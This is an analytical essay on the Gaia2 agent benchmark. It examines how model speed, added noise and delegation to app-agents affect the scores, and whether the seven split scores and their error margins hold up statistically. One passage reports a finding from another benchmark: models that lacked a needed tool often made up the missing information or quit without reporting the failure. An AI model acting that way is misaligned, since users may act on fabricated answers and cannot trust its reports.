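GPT-5 (high) was very slow. When the developers limited its runs to 30 minutes, its score fell by about 10 points on Execution and 20 on Search, so roughly one in seven of its successful Execution runs and one in four of its successful Search runs had taken more than half an hour. By contrast, the older GPT-4o scored only 8.3 on Execution but 5.8 on Time, the fourth-best Time score of the 14 models.

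The evidence supports the claim that a model will miss a deadline if it reasons for too long, but it doesn't establish a general law. How much reasoning a model can do before the deadline depends on how fast it runs.

### The server is part of the score

The default clock excludes server outages, but it measures generation time on the computer that sends the request, so a slow response from a busy server would probably still count against the model.

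The developers also ran scenarios in real time. Proprietary models scored lower, largely because their providers limited how often the agent could send requests. *ARE* leaves out these results because nobody could reproduce them, and recommends running open-weight models on one's own servers when response time is critical. But then the Time score depends on the hardware. In the cab example, the model that takes 40 seconds can't both wait for replies and meet the deadline, but it could on a server twice as fast.

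A provider can make a model respond faster or slower without changing the model itself, so time scores go out of date sooner than the others. The scores from September 2025 describe the services as they were that month.

The newer models that Feng and colleagues ran as single agents scored between 21.9 (DeepSeek-V3.2) and 28.1 (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) on Time, compared with a best score of 8.5 in 2025. It is unclear which clock the runs used. If they used the default clock, these scores would be a large improvement, even allowing for the small samples. If they used instant mode, the scores would be about level with Claude 4 Sonnet's 26.7.

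The same experiments suggest that coordinating several agents can take extra time. AOrchestra, a system that creates a new agent for each part of a task once the previous agent has finished, solved 46 of 96 Execution scenarios, compared with 39 for a single agent. But it solved only 16 Time scenarios, compared with 24 for the single agent. Handing work from one agent to another may have caused delays, though AOrchestra may also have made more mistakes about what to do.

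One of its failures was of the second kind. The user wanted a cab only if a guest called Deniz confirmed within three minutes of receiving an email. AOrchestra's first agent requested a 180-second wait and concluded that no confirmation had come. A second agent checked the inbox and reached the same conclusion.

POrchestra, Feng and colleagues' adjustable team, nearly failed the same scenario. Its agent received a notification of an email from Deniz but concluded that the three minutes were already over. It asked the coordinating agent, which told it to read the email. The agent then booked the cab and passed. A faster model could still have made this mistake, because the agent had misjudged whether the deadline had passed.

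### Tests that separate slowness from bad decisions

*Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) tests agents under time pressure with three games, Freeway, Snake and Overcooked, that keep running while the model reasons. Even leading models had trouble making decisions that were both sound and timely. The paper also introduces AgileThinker, an agent that runs quick reactions and slower planning in parallel. As the games became harder and faster, it did better than agents that used only one of the two.

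An agent could also learn to choose how long to think. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model with 4 billion parameters to do this in Snake and Frogger, where a frog must cross a road without being hit by a car. The game moves on each time the model generates a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move. Because the clock counts tokens instead of seconds, the results don't depend on the server's speed.

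They also sorted the failures into logic errors, where the agent makes a bad move such as stepping in front of a car, and real-time errors, where a car hits the frog while the agent is still thinking. The table shows the percentage of games that ended each way on a version of Frogger that the agents hadn't trained on. Fewer tokens per update mean more time pressure.

| Agent | Tokens per update | Won | Logic error | Real-time error |
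|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without time pressure | 400 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 50.8 |
| Trained without time pressure | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Trained with a fixed limit on thinking | 400 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Trained with a fixed limit on thinking | 50 | 24.2 | 75.8 | 0.0 |
| Trained to choose how long to think | 400 | 94.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Trained to choose how long to think | 50 | 69.3 | 11.7 | 19.0 |

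At 50 tokens per update, the agent trained without time pressure never made a bad move but never won. Its score alone would make it look incompetent, much like GPT-5 (high) on Gaia2's default clock. A fixed limit on thinking got rid of the real-time errors, but the agent then made many more bad moves under high pressure.

These results support what Froger and colleagues call adaptive compute: thinking briefly when a task is urgent and longer when there is time. Schneider and colleagues achieved this by training the model in games that kept running while it reasoned, and by gradually increasing the time pressure. They also showed the model each change in the game while it was still thinking. In Snake, adding this to real-time training raised the average reward from 0.56 to 0.94 at 200 tokens per update, on the kinds of task used in training. Gaia2's scaffold delivers new information only between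 steps, so a slow model may spend most of a minute reasoning about a situation that has already changed.

AgileThinker did poorly in this comparison, averaging only 18 percent reward on unfamiliar tasks. But it was running on the small model trained without time pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do with a stronger model.

The training may not work as well for a large model that manages email and calendars. The experiments used one small model in simple two-dimensional games, and gradually increasing the time pressure requires control over how fast the environment changes. Counting tokens makes the test repeatable but treats all models as equally fast per token, so someone choosing an assistant for urgent errands would still need to know how many seconds each one takes to respond.

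## How much of a low noise score is caused by noise?

The Noise split reruns Gaia2-mini with faulty tools and irrelevant events added. An agent may fail a Noise scenario because of the noise or because it would have failed anyway, and you can only tell which by running the same scenarios without noise. Gaia2's developers have published this comparison for one model, Claude 4 Sonnet. About nine in ten of its failures at the default noise level would probably have happened without noise.

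### What the developers add

*ARE* describes three kinds of perturbation:

- Random failures: each tool call has a 10 percent chance of failing.
- Altered tools: the developers change a tool's description or its signature (the names and types of the inputs it accepts).
- Irrelevant events: ten random events per minute, such as new emails or new products in the shop, occur while the agent works.

These are the default rates, and anyone who uses the platform can change them.

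Even a 10 percent failure rate adds up over a long task. One of the published Execution scenarios needs nine write actions. The chance that all nine work on the first attempt is only 39 percent (0.9 to the ninth power), and the agent has to read things too. An agent that gave up after any error would fail most scenarios of this length. But an agent that repeats each failed call needs only ten attempts on average to complete nine writes.

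Repeating a call helps only if the verifier leaves failed calls out of its count check, as it presumably does.

Slow models get more irrelevant events, because the events follow the simulated clock. A model that takes 4 seconds per step gets about two events every three steps, while one that takes 40 seconds gets six or seven per step. GPT-5 (high) needed more than half an hour for some scenarios, long enough for 300 events. The model doesn't see all of them, however, because the default notification setting notifies it of stray emails but not of new products.

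Some stray events may also make a recorded solution wrong. For example, if a user asks how many emails arrived today, every stray email changes the answer. It is unclear whether Gaia2-mini contains any scenarios like this.

### Claude 4 Sonnet with and without noise

The developers checked the noise mechanisms by running Claude 4 Sonnet on Gaia2-mini at four noise levels, changing the rates of tool failures and random events together.

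| Noise level | Score | Scenarios solved out of 160 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 50 |
| Low | 35.0 | 56 |
| Medium (Gaia2's default) | 23.8 | 38 |
| High | 8.1 | 13 |

The last column assumes a single run at each level. The developers don't say how many runs they did, but all four scores correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of 160, which would be unlikely with three runs.

The default noise lowered Claude's score by 7.4 points, or 12 scenarios. Claude failed 110 scenarios without noise and 122 with it, so roughly 90 percent of its failures in the noisy run would have happened anyway. The 12 is a net figure, so noise may have caused more failures than that while Claude passed a few other scenarios by luck. The developers don't list which scenarios failed at each noise level.

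The 7.4 points are also only a rough estimate. Claude solved six extra scenarios at the low noise level, probably by chance, since a little noise is unlikely to have helped. The drop at the default level is only twice as large. The effect is clear at the high level, where Claude lost about three-quarters of its successes. It is harder to say what this means for a real phone, because the developers don't give the failure and event rates behind "low" and "high".

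Froger and colleagues say that the decline in scores matches their intuitions. This is a weak check on the noise mechanisms, because scores would also fall if the noise made some scenarios impossible. A better check would be to run a script that carries out the oracle actions in the noisy environment and repeats every call that fails. No agent could be expected to pass a scenario that this script couldn't.

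Claude 4 Sonnet scores 27.7 on Noise in the main results but 23.8 in this experiment, on what should be the same test. Neither paper explains the difference. The 27.7 is an average over three runs, and a single run could easily score four points lower by chance. The 7.4-point drop is the fairer estimate of the effect of noise, since both of its scores come from the same experiment. Subtracting 27.7 from the clean score of 31.2 would reduce the estimate to 3.5 points.

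Both papers also say that more noise lowers performance "across models". Their tables contain only the row for Claude 4 Sonnet.

### A rough estimate for other models

For the other models, the mean of the five core split scores can serve as an estimate of the clean-run score, because Gaia2-mini draws equally on all five splits. Feng and colleagues report 32 scenarios each for Execution, Search, Adaptability and Time, which leaves 32 of the 160 for Ambiguity. The table applies this estimate to eight of the fourteen models that Froger and colleagues tested.

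| Model | Mean of core splits | Noise | Points lost | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 48.2 | 35.4 | 12.8 | 73% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 40.1 | 31.2 | 8.9 | 78% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37.6 | 27.7 | 9.9 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0 | 20.4 | 7.6 | 73% |
| Kimi K2 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 1.9 | 91% |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 20.6 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 18.1 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 38% |
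| GPT-4o | 8.4 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 55% |

On these figures, GPT-5 (high) failed 65 percent of the scenarios with noise and would have failed about 52 percent without it, so four-fifths of its failures would have happened anyway. For Kimi K2, 98 percent of failures would have happened without noise.

The estimate is 6.4 points too high for Claude 4 Sonnet, whose core splits average 37.6 but whose measured clean score on Gaia2-mini was 31.2. The scenarios in Gaia2-mini may be harder than average, or the run may have scored low by chance. The error is almost as large as many of the losses in the table.

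If Gaia2-mini were harder for every model in the same proportion, GPT-5 (high) would have a clean score of about 40 and would have lost fewer than 5 points to noise, not 13. But Kimi K2 would have a clean score of about 17, which is lower than its noisy score. The same correction therefore can't be right for both models, unless chance raised Kimi K2's Noise score.

#### Points lost or share kept?

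Points lost and share kept can rank models in opposite orders, because a model that solves few scenarios has few points to lose. GPT-5 (high) lost more points than any of the other thirteen models, yet it kept 73 percent of its estimated clean score, compared with 64 percent for GPT-5 (minimal), which lost only 7.5 points. GPT-4o is a more extreme case, since it lost only 3.8 points but almost half of its successes.

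The drop in points is the better guide to how many more errands will fail in a noisy environment. The share is the better measure of robustness, because it estimates how often an agent still completes a task under noise when it could have completed that task without noise. But the share is unreliable for weak models. One extra success per run of 160 would raise GPT-4o's share by about seven percentage points.

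The five models with the highest core means kept between 73 and 78 percent of those means on Noise, and ranked in the same order as on the core splits. A developer would learn little about these models from their Noise scores that the core scores didn't already show.

The weaker models vary more in how much of their score they keep when noise is added. Qwen3-235B Thinking kept only 38 percent, which is a large drop even if its Noise score comes from a single run. Its long reasoning may have exposed it to more stray events, but GPT-5 (high) was also slow and kept almost three-quarters. Grok-4's score appears to have barely dropped, from 16.0 to 15.6, but Froger and colleagues frequently had trouble with empty responses from xAI, which provides Grok-4, so even its runs without added noise had faults.

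The actual clean scores almost certainly exist and could replace this estimate. Every model in the table ran all 800 core scenarios without noise, including the 160 in Gaia2-mini. Anyone with the logs that Meta publishes for its leaderboard could calculate each model's clean score on those 160 scenarios without running anything new.

Feng and colleagues report clean scores for three newer models on four-fifths of Gaia2-mini, but they didn't run the Noise split, so the noisy scores needed for comparison are missing.

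### Missed errors, bad retries or distraction?

A Noise score doesn't show why noise made a run fail. The agent may have overlooked an error, retried badly or reacted to a stray email. Because the platform has separate settings for tool failures and random events, the developers could run Gaia2-mini with only one switched on. They haven't published such a test, so the best evidence on causes comes from other benchmarks.

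In June 2026, Zhu, Ma and colleagues, in *When Tools Fail*, introduced ToolMaze, which sorts tool failures in two ways. A failure can be explicit, with an error message, or implicit, without one. It can also be temporary or permanent. Each combination calls for a different response:

| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Try again | Find another tool or another way |
| Implicit | Notice that the result is wrong, then try again | Notice that the result is wrong, then find another way |

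ToolMaze also varies how the steps of a task depend on one another, to distinguish agents that make a new plan from agents that try things blindly until something works.

Gaia2's random failures seem to be explicit and temporary, which is the easiest combination to handle. An agent that blindly retries every failed call should cope with nearly all of them, so a good Noise score is weak evidence that the agent would notice a tool returning wrong data. Blind retries can also do harm outside the simulation. For example, if a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that retries will pay twice.

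Permanent failures seem to cause a different kind of mistake. *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025) introduces Fail-TaLMs, a benchmark built from 906 real-world tools in 21 categories. In some tasks, a necessary tool, such as the one for checking flights, is unavailable. Models often made up the missing information, or stopped without reporting the failure or looking for an alternative. The made-up answer is worse for a user, who may act on it, but in Gaia2 both would simply count as failed runs.

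An experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests that problems without an error message are also harder for multi-agent systems. They tested versions of their system in which the coordinating agent stepped in only when another agent finished or hit an error. These versions had trouble detecting that a plan needed adjusting without an explicit error.

*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) adds noise to existing benchmarks, including tau2-bench, so each noisy task can be compared with a clean version, a comparison Gaia2 mostly lacks. Some of the noise affects what the user says and some affects the tools. All the models did worse under both kinds, and models from every family were more sensitive to tool noise. The researchers caution that this last result may partly reflect the simulated user, whose behavior varies and is hard to control.

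*AgentNoiseBench* also found that general reasoning ability and robustness to noise were not strongly correlated. The Gaia2 results are compatible with this, even though the strongest models on the core splits also led on Noise. A Noise score combines general ability with robustness, so a capable model can lead on it without being unusually robust. Kimi K2 did better than GPT-5 (high) on the estimated share kept, which is closer to what *AgentNoiseBench* calls robustness.

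There is less evidence about distraction. An example from Feng and colleagues shows that an irrelevant message can delay an agent even when the agent handles it correctly. In the scenario where the user wants a cab only if Deniz confirms, POrchestra's agent had just emailed Deniz when it received a notification about an email from someone else. The agent paused and asked the coordinating agent whether the email needed action. The coordinator told it to check the message, ignore it if it was unrelated and keep watching for Deniz's reply. One such interruption causes little delay, but at Gaia2's default rate of ten random events per minute, an agent that paused for every stray email could spend much of its time on them and miss a deadline.

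## Does the agent-to-agent split measure collaboration?

The Agent2Agent split measures delegation, which is only one part of collaboration. It uses the same 160 scenarios as the Noise split, but the main agent (the one that talks to the user) can reach each app only by messaging that app's app-agent.

Froger and colleagues took the idea from Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in April 2025 to let separately built agents work together. If shops and airlines start offering agents instead of programming interfaces, a personal assistant will have to order shoes by writing to the shop's agent.

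### How the main agent works through others

An app-agent acts only when the main agent calls on it. It then carries out one subtask with its app's tools and sends back a report. The main agent sees only this report, not the results of the tool calls. By default, the main agent and the app-agents run on the same model in the same scaffold.

In the Search task about the city where most of the user's friends live, a successful exchange might go like this:

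1. The main agent asks the Chats agent for the name of everyone with whom the user has at least one one-to-one conversation, leaving out group chats.
2. The Chats agent reads through the conversations and reports 30 names.
3. The main agent passes the 30 names to the Contacts agent and asks for each person's city.
4. The Contacts agent looks them up and reports the cities.
5. The main agent counts the cities, settles any tie by the alphabet and answers the user.

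The main agent can spoil this at step 1 by asking only for "the user's friends" without passing on the definition of a friend from the user's original request. At step 2, the Chats agent might stop after the first page of conversations and report 12 names. The main agent can't see that there were more pages, but it could ask whether the list is complete.

Tasks that change something carry a further risk, because the verifier checks what happened on the phone, whichever agent did it. If the Emails agent sends a message but doesn't report this clearly, and the main agent asks again, the user's friend may get the email twice, which would fail the run.

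### Which parts of collaboration are missing?

To do well, a main agent has to divide the task, know what each app-agent can do, give it enough context and judge whether its report is good enough. These skills matter to anyone who delegates work.

But the app-agents have no goals of their own, so the main agent never has to negotiate. A real shop's agent would work for the shop and might recommend the more expensive shoes. The app-agents also never start work on their own, and they share no responsibility for the outcome. *ARE* acknowledges this, describing the other agents as part of the environment rather than as equal partners.

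*MultiAgentBench* (2025) tests more aspects of collaboration than Gaia2 does. Its agents work together on tasks such as writing research proposals and building in Minecraft, and compete in bargaining and in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles. It scores progress toward milestones and the quality of the coordination as well as the final result. It also compares ways of organizing a team. On the research tasks, a network in which agents could talk to one another directly did better than a chain or the one arrangement Gaia2 tests, a star with one agent in the center.

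Gaia2 also doesn't separately score how well the main agent delegates. A run that fails because the main agent wrote a vague request looks the same as one that fails because an app-agent misused a tool. Since the same model runs every agent, a model that gets better at using tools will probably score higher even if it delegates no better.

The developers counted how many app-agents each main agent started. The numbers were similar across models, but the top scorers started more. The developers take this as a sign that those models divide tasks better, but it may also be a result of success, because a failed turn ends the run before the model can start more.

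### Does delegation help weaker models?

In their talk, Froger and colleagues said that delegation helps weaker models, while strong models do equally well alone or with app-agents. They tested this with Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 4 Sonnet by varying the share of apps accessed through agents from none to all.

As the share of app-agents rose, Llama made fewer errors per tool call, and each extra attempt added more to its chance of solving a scenario at least once. Claude's score per token stayed flat. Llama's gain was not measured per token, and an attempt with app-agents may well use more tokens than one without them, so the gain could shrink or disappear on that measure.

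The drop in Llama's errors may have little to do with collaboration. A single agent has to choose among 101 tools, while an app-agent sees only its own app's tools, about eight on average. The developers attribute the drop to having fewer tools to choose from. A single agent that saw only one app's tools at a time might improve just as much, and testing one would show whether the messages between agents help at all.

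The main results only weakly support the claim about weaker models. The table compares each model's Agent2Agent score with its mean score on the core splits, which is again a rough estimate of what it would score alone on these scenarios.

| Model | Alone (estimate) | Agent2Agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.5 | 4.6 | +0.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.3 | 9.2 | +1.9 |
| GPT-4o | 8.4 | 5.2 | −3.2 |
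| Kimi K2 | 20.7 | 18.3 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.0 | 20.4 | −7.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 37.6 | 27.9 | −9.7 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 37.8 | 24.6 | −13.2 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 48.2 | 17.9 | −30.3 |

Of the fourteen models in the paper, only the two Llama models score above this estimate with app-agents. Maverick's gain is about three scenarios out of 160, which could be chance. Weak models evidently don't always benefit from delegation, since GPT-4o is about as weak as Maverick when it works alone but appears to have lost more than a third of its successes.

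The claim about strong models clearly doesn't hold for GPT-5 (high), but it fits Claude 4 Sonnet better than the table suggests. Claude scored 31.2 when it ran these scenarios alone without noise, so its true loss is probably about three points, which is also within the range of chance.

### Mixed teams of strong and weak models

The developers also built teams in which the main agent and the app-agents ran on different models. All the apps were behind agents, and each team ran the scenarios three times. The results for the two mixed teams are uncertain, because the paper's table and its text give them the opposite way round:

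| Main agent | App-agents | Score in the table | Score in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 4 Maverick | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Claude 4 Sonnet | 18.3 | 16.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Llama 4 Maverick | 16.2 | 18.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | 29.3 | 29.3 |

The earlier *ARE* paper contains the same contradiction, so it doesn't settle which version is right.

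This matters to a developer who can afford the stronger model in only one role. It should go to the app-agents if the table is right, and to the main agent if the text is right. But the two mixed teams differ by only 2.1 points, and a score of 18.3 in the main results has a standard error of 1.8, so the teams may be equally good.

Putting Claude in either role roughly doubled the all-Llama score, and putting it in both more than tripled it. Good work in one role can't make up for bad work in the other, whether the main agent asks for the wrong things or the app-agents use their tools badly.

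Froger and colleagues conclude that mixed teams "can outperform monolithic models through effective delegation". Their scores support this only when the single model is the weaker one. Both mixed teams did much worse than either the all-Claude team or Claude working alone. A mixed team could still be worth using if it were far cheaper, but Froger and colleagues don't report what these teams cost to run.

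The experiment is more useful as a template for a better test. With Claude as the app-agents throughout, changing the main agent from Llama to Claude raised the score by 11 or 13 points, depending on which version of the results is right. None of that gain can come from better use of the apps' tools. The main agent also has to understand the request and work out the answer, so the score doesn't measure delegation alone. But if every model directed the same app-agents, the scores would measure delegation better than the published ones do.

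### Why did GPT-5 do worse with more reasoning?

GPT-5 did better on most splits the more it reasoned, but on Agent2Agent it improved from minimal to low reasoning and then got worse. The Noise split uses the same scenarios as Agent2Agent, so the two are easy to compare.

| Version | Noise | Agent2Agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 13.1 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 28.3 | 24.6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 35.4 | 17.9 |

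GPT-5 (high) succeeded on about 32 fewer of 480 attempts than GPT-5 (low) on Agent2Agent, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-5 (high) did better than GPT-5 (low) on the same scenarios when the difficulty was noise, so the scenarios can't be the reason.

One hypothesis is that GPT-5 (high) ran out of time. It was already very slow when it worked alone, and delegation adds rounds of text generation. A single agent looks up a contact with one tool call. With app-agents, the main agent writes a request, the app-agent makes the call, and the app-agent writes a report. If each step takes a minute, the lookup takes three minutes instead of one.

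No source confirms that this happened on Agent2Agent. Froger and colleagues say that a timeout can end a run, but not how long the timeout is or how often it ended one. Hugging Face's sample command for running the core splits sets a 300-second limit. The published scores can't all come from runs with that limit, since some of GPT-5 (high)'s successful runs on those splits took more than half an hour.

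A simpler version of the hypothesis, that GPT-5 (high) missed the deadlines in the Time scenarios, can explain only about half a point of the 6.7-point gap. Those scenarios make up a fifth of the set, and GPT-5 (low) solved only 2.3 percent of them in the core results.

Claude's results are compatible with the hypothesis. Extra reasoning raised Claude 4 Sonnet's Agent2Agent score from 27.9 to 32.5, so reasoning doesn't always make an agent worse at delegating. Claude was also much faster than GPT-5 (high).

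Other problems could also explain the scores. GPT-5 (high) might have written instructions that its app-agents misunderstood, or its app-agents might have made extra changes that caused runs to fail the verifier's count. Long exchanges might also have contained more text than the model could take in, which ends a run as a failure. The logs should show which of these happened. If most of the failed runs ended in a timeout, GPT-5 (high)'s 17.9 reflects its speed much more than its ability to work with other agents.

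### When do teams beat single agents?

The main agent can't choose to work alone in the Agent2Agent split, so the split can't test whether an agent can identify which tasks benefit from a team. Other researchers have compared teams with single agents on tasks that either could do.

The largest comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025). It tested a single agent and four kinds of team on four benchmarks, with models from three families, for 180 configurations in all. All configurations had the same tools and token budgets, so a team couldn't score higher just by using more computing power.

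The results depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, where agents can work on separate parts at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did about 81 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on the previous one, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. Team design also mattered. On web browsing, a team whose agents talked directly to one another did about 9 percent better than a single agent, while a team with a central coordinator did almost no better. Coordination overhead also hurt performance more on tasks that needed many tools.

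Gaia2's main agent is a central coordinator, and its scenarios often require many tools and steps that depend on earlier ones. Given these findings, we would expect most models to lose points on Agent2Agent, and they seem to. Part of the loss may come from the team's design, because the main agent is given one agent per app and can't change that.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents helped little or not at all once a single agent could solve about 45 percent of the tasks. The Gaia2 results fit this only loosely. GPT-5 (high), the only model with an estimated score above 45 percent, lost the most with app-agents. But Claude 4 Sonnet gained nothing from them, though it solved only 31 percent of the scenarios alone, and GPT-4o, which solved far fewer, apparently got worse.

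Central coordination did have one clear advantage in these experiments, which was that it limited errors. Agents that worked independently multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams with a coordinator, which can catch a mistake before it spreads. Gaia2's main agent could also catch mistakes by questioning doubtful reports, though the scores don't show how often it does.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures found in the logs of several popular multi-agent systems into 14 kinds, in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. The second group includes agents that withhold information, ignore what another agent told them, or fail to ask when an instruction is unclear. Sorting Gaia2's failed Agent2Agent runs in the same way would separate bad delegation from ordinary mistakes with an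 app.

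## Do seven scores mean seven separate abilities?

The seven scores probably don't measure seven separate abilities. In the 2025 results, models that did well on one Gaia2 split tended to do well on most of the others, and only the Time scores clearly departed from this pattern.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so in perfect proportion, 0 if they show no such pattern, and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. Froger and colleagues don't report correlations between the splits, but we calculated them from the fourteen rows of their score table:

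| Split | Correlation with Execution |
|---|---|
| Adaptability | 0.98 |
| Noise | 0.92 |
| Ambiguity | 0.89 |
| Agent2Agent | 0.84 |
| Search | 0.81 |
| Time | 0.40 |

The six splits other than Time correlate with one another at 0.85 on average, while Time correlates with them at only 0.19 to 0.55.

This suggests that the benchmark mostly measures one general ability to get things done on the phone, plus speed. A principal component analysis gives a similar result. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, and by our calculation that sum captures about 78 percent of the variation in all seven scores.

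But this is weak evidence, because the fourteen rows come from only ten models. GPT-5 appears three times, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B appear twice each. Even if all the rows were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation between Execution and Time would run from −0.17 to 0.77. Removing a single row can also change the correlations a lot. Without Grok-4, the correlation between Execution and Search rises from 0.81 to 0.95. Without GPT-5 (high), the correlation between Execution and Time rises from 0.40 to 0.64.

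The benchmark's design also raises the correlations. A fifth of the Noise scenarios are Execution scenarios with noise added, so those two scores would be correlated even if robustness to noise were a separate ability. All the splits use the same phone, scaffold and verifier, so an agent that has trouble with the tool-call format will score lower on every split.

Benchmarks with the same format can rank models more similarly than benchmarks on the same subject. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 53 models ranked on dozens of benchmarks. One analysis covered benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, some with multiple-choice questions and some with free-text answers. In that analysis, sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did.

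### How large are the margins of error?

The margins published with Gaia2's scores are standard errors, which estimate how much a score typically differs from its true value by chance. For a success rate *p* over *n* independent attempts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Claude 4 Sonnet solved 58 percent of its 480 Execution attempts. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error would be √(0.58 × 0.42 / 480), or about 2.3 percentage points, which matches the published margin. But the agent tried each of 160 scenarios three times, and an agent that solves a scenario once is more likely to solve it again. If the three attempts always had the same result, the repeats would add no information, and the standard error would be √(0.58 × 0.42 / 160), or 3.9 points.

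Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent. He recommends averaging the attempts at each question first, then calculating the standard error across questions. For Claude's Execution score, that standard error would be between 2.3 and 3.9.

The exact figure depends on the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from some tasks being harder than others. The rest comes from the agent's inconsistency. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured this correlation on the original GAIA, with 64 runs per question. It ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on the easiest. With three runs and an intraclass correlation of *r*, Claude's standard error would be 3.9 × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/3).

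We can estimate *r* for Gaia2 itself from the English runs by Caciolai and colleagues, who reported how often models solved a scenario at least once in three attempts and how often they solved it all three times. The estimates for Execution, Search and Adaptability are between about 0.3 and 0.6. Claude's standard error would then be 2.9 to 3.4 points, so the published margins should probably be about a quarter to a half wider.

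More runs would reduce the standard error only slightly. With *r* at 0.5, it is 3.2 points with three runs and would still be 2.8 with unlimited runs, because the benchmark has only 160 scenarios per split. For a fixed budget, Mustahsan and colleagues recommend running more tasks before repeating any.

Miller adds that the true margin of error can be even larger when questions come in related groups. On one reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the simple one. Gaia2's scenarios are also grouped, because each takes place in one of ten simulated phones. If a model handles one phone unusually badly, many of its failures will have the same cause. Nobody seems to have checked how much this affects Gaia2's margin of error.

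#### Margins that don't match the number of runs

Like Grok-4's row on Meta's leaderboard, the row for DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus lists three runs but has margins that fit a single run. The model scored 43.1 ± 3.9 on Execution, and all seven of its scores correspond to whole numbers of scenarios out of 160. That would be very unlikely with three runs, so the row probably comes from one.

GPT-OSS 120B's Ambiguity score is 8.3 ± 1.3 in the paper but 8.3 ± 0.2 on the leaderboard. Comparing the totals of three runs that solved, say, 13, 13 and 14 scenarios gives the smaller margin. That margin estimates how much the score would change if the model attempted the same scenarios again, but it leaves out the larger uncertainty about how the model would do on other scenarios of the same kind.

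### Which gaps between models survive?

The next table compares the top two models overall, GPT-5 (high) and Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking. The last two columns show the smallest gap between their scores that chance is unlikely to explain (at the 95 percent level), first with the published margins and then with the wider margins that would apply if repeated attempts at a task always gave the same result.

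| Split | GPT-5's lead | Gap needed, published margins | Gap needed, wider margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | 7.1 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Search | 19.0 | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Ambiguity | 24.6 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
| Adaptability | −1.7 | 6.2 | 10.8 |
| Time | −8.5 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Noise | 4.2 | 6.0 | 10.3 |
| Agent2Agent | −14.6 | 5.4 | 9.4 |

GPT-5's leads on Search and Ambiguity hold with either the published margins of error or wider ones, as do Claude's on Time and Agent2Agent. The gaps on Adaptability and Noise could easily be chance. GPT-5's lead on Execution holds only with the published margins, which are probably too narrow.

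GPT-5's own score on Agent2Agent drops from 24.6 with low reasoning to 17.9 with high. This drop also exceeds the published margins but not the wider ones.

A better test could settle such cases using the public logs, without new runs. Miller recommends comparing two models scenario by scenario instead of by their averages. Both models attempted the same scenarios and probably did poorly on many of the same ones, so much of the uncertainty about scenario difficulty cancels out. If the two models' results correlated at 0.5 across scenarios, the gap needed to tell them apart would shrink by about 30 percent, and GPT-5's lead on Execution would probably be large enough.

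Someone who searches the whole table for gaps needs a stricter significance test. Fourteen rows and seven splits allow 637 pairwise comparisons, and about 32 of these would pass a 95 percent test by chance even if all the models were equally good.

Gaia2 still reports its uncertainty better than most benchmarks do. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

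### What does the mean hide?

The overall Gaia2 score is steadier than any split score because errors on different splits partly cancel out. Combining the published margins of error gives GPT-5 (high) a standard error of about 0.7 points overall, compared with around 2 on most splits. Its overall lead of 4.3 points over Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking is therefore more secure than its lead on Execution, though the true margin of error is somewhat wider because the splits share scenarios.

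But the mean gives Time the same weight as every other split, even though slow responses alone can reduce a model's Time score to zero. If we replace GPT-5 (high)'s Time score with its score in instant mode, where thinking takes no time, its overall score rises from 42.1 to 47.0. The same change raises Claude 4 Sonnet from 34.8 to 37.5, so GPT-5's lead grows by more than two points. Which overall score is more useful depends on whether the user has deadlines.

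Time scenarios also make up a fifth of Gaia2-mini, so they appear again in Noise and Agent2Agent. If those splits use the default clock, a model that was too slow for every Time scenario but perfect at everything else would score 80 overall.

Each of the 160 scenarios in Gaia2-mini counts three times, once in its core split and once in each of the two augmented splits. They make up 20 percent of the 800 distinct scenarios but determine 43 percent of the overall score. If one of them is faulty, it affects three of the seven scores.

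Equal weights also don't give the splits equal influence on the ranking. Time scores range only from 0 to 8.5, while Search scores range from 11.5 to 79.6, so doing well on Search can raise a model's mean above the others' far more than doing well on Time. The low Time scores reduce every model's mean but do little to change the order.

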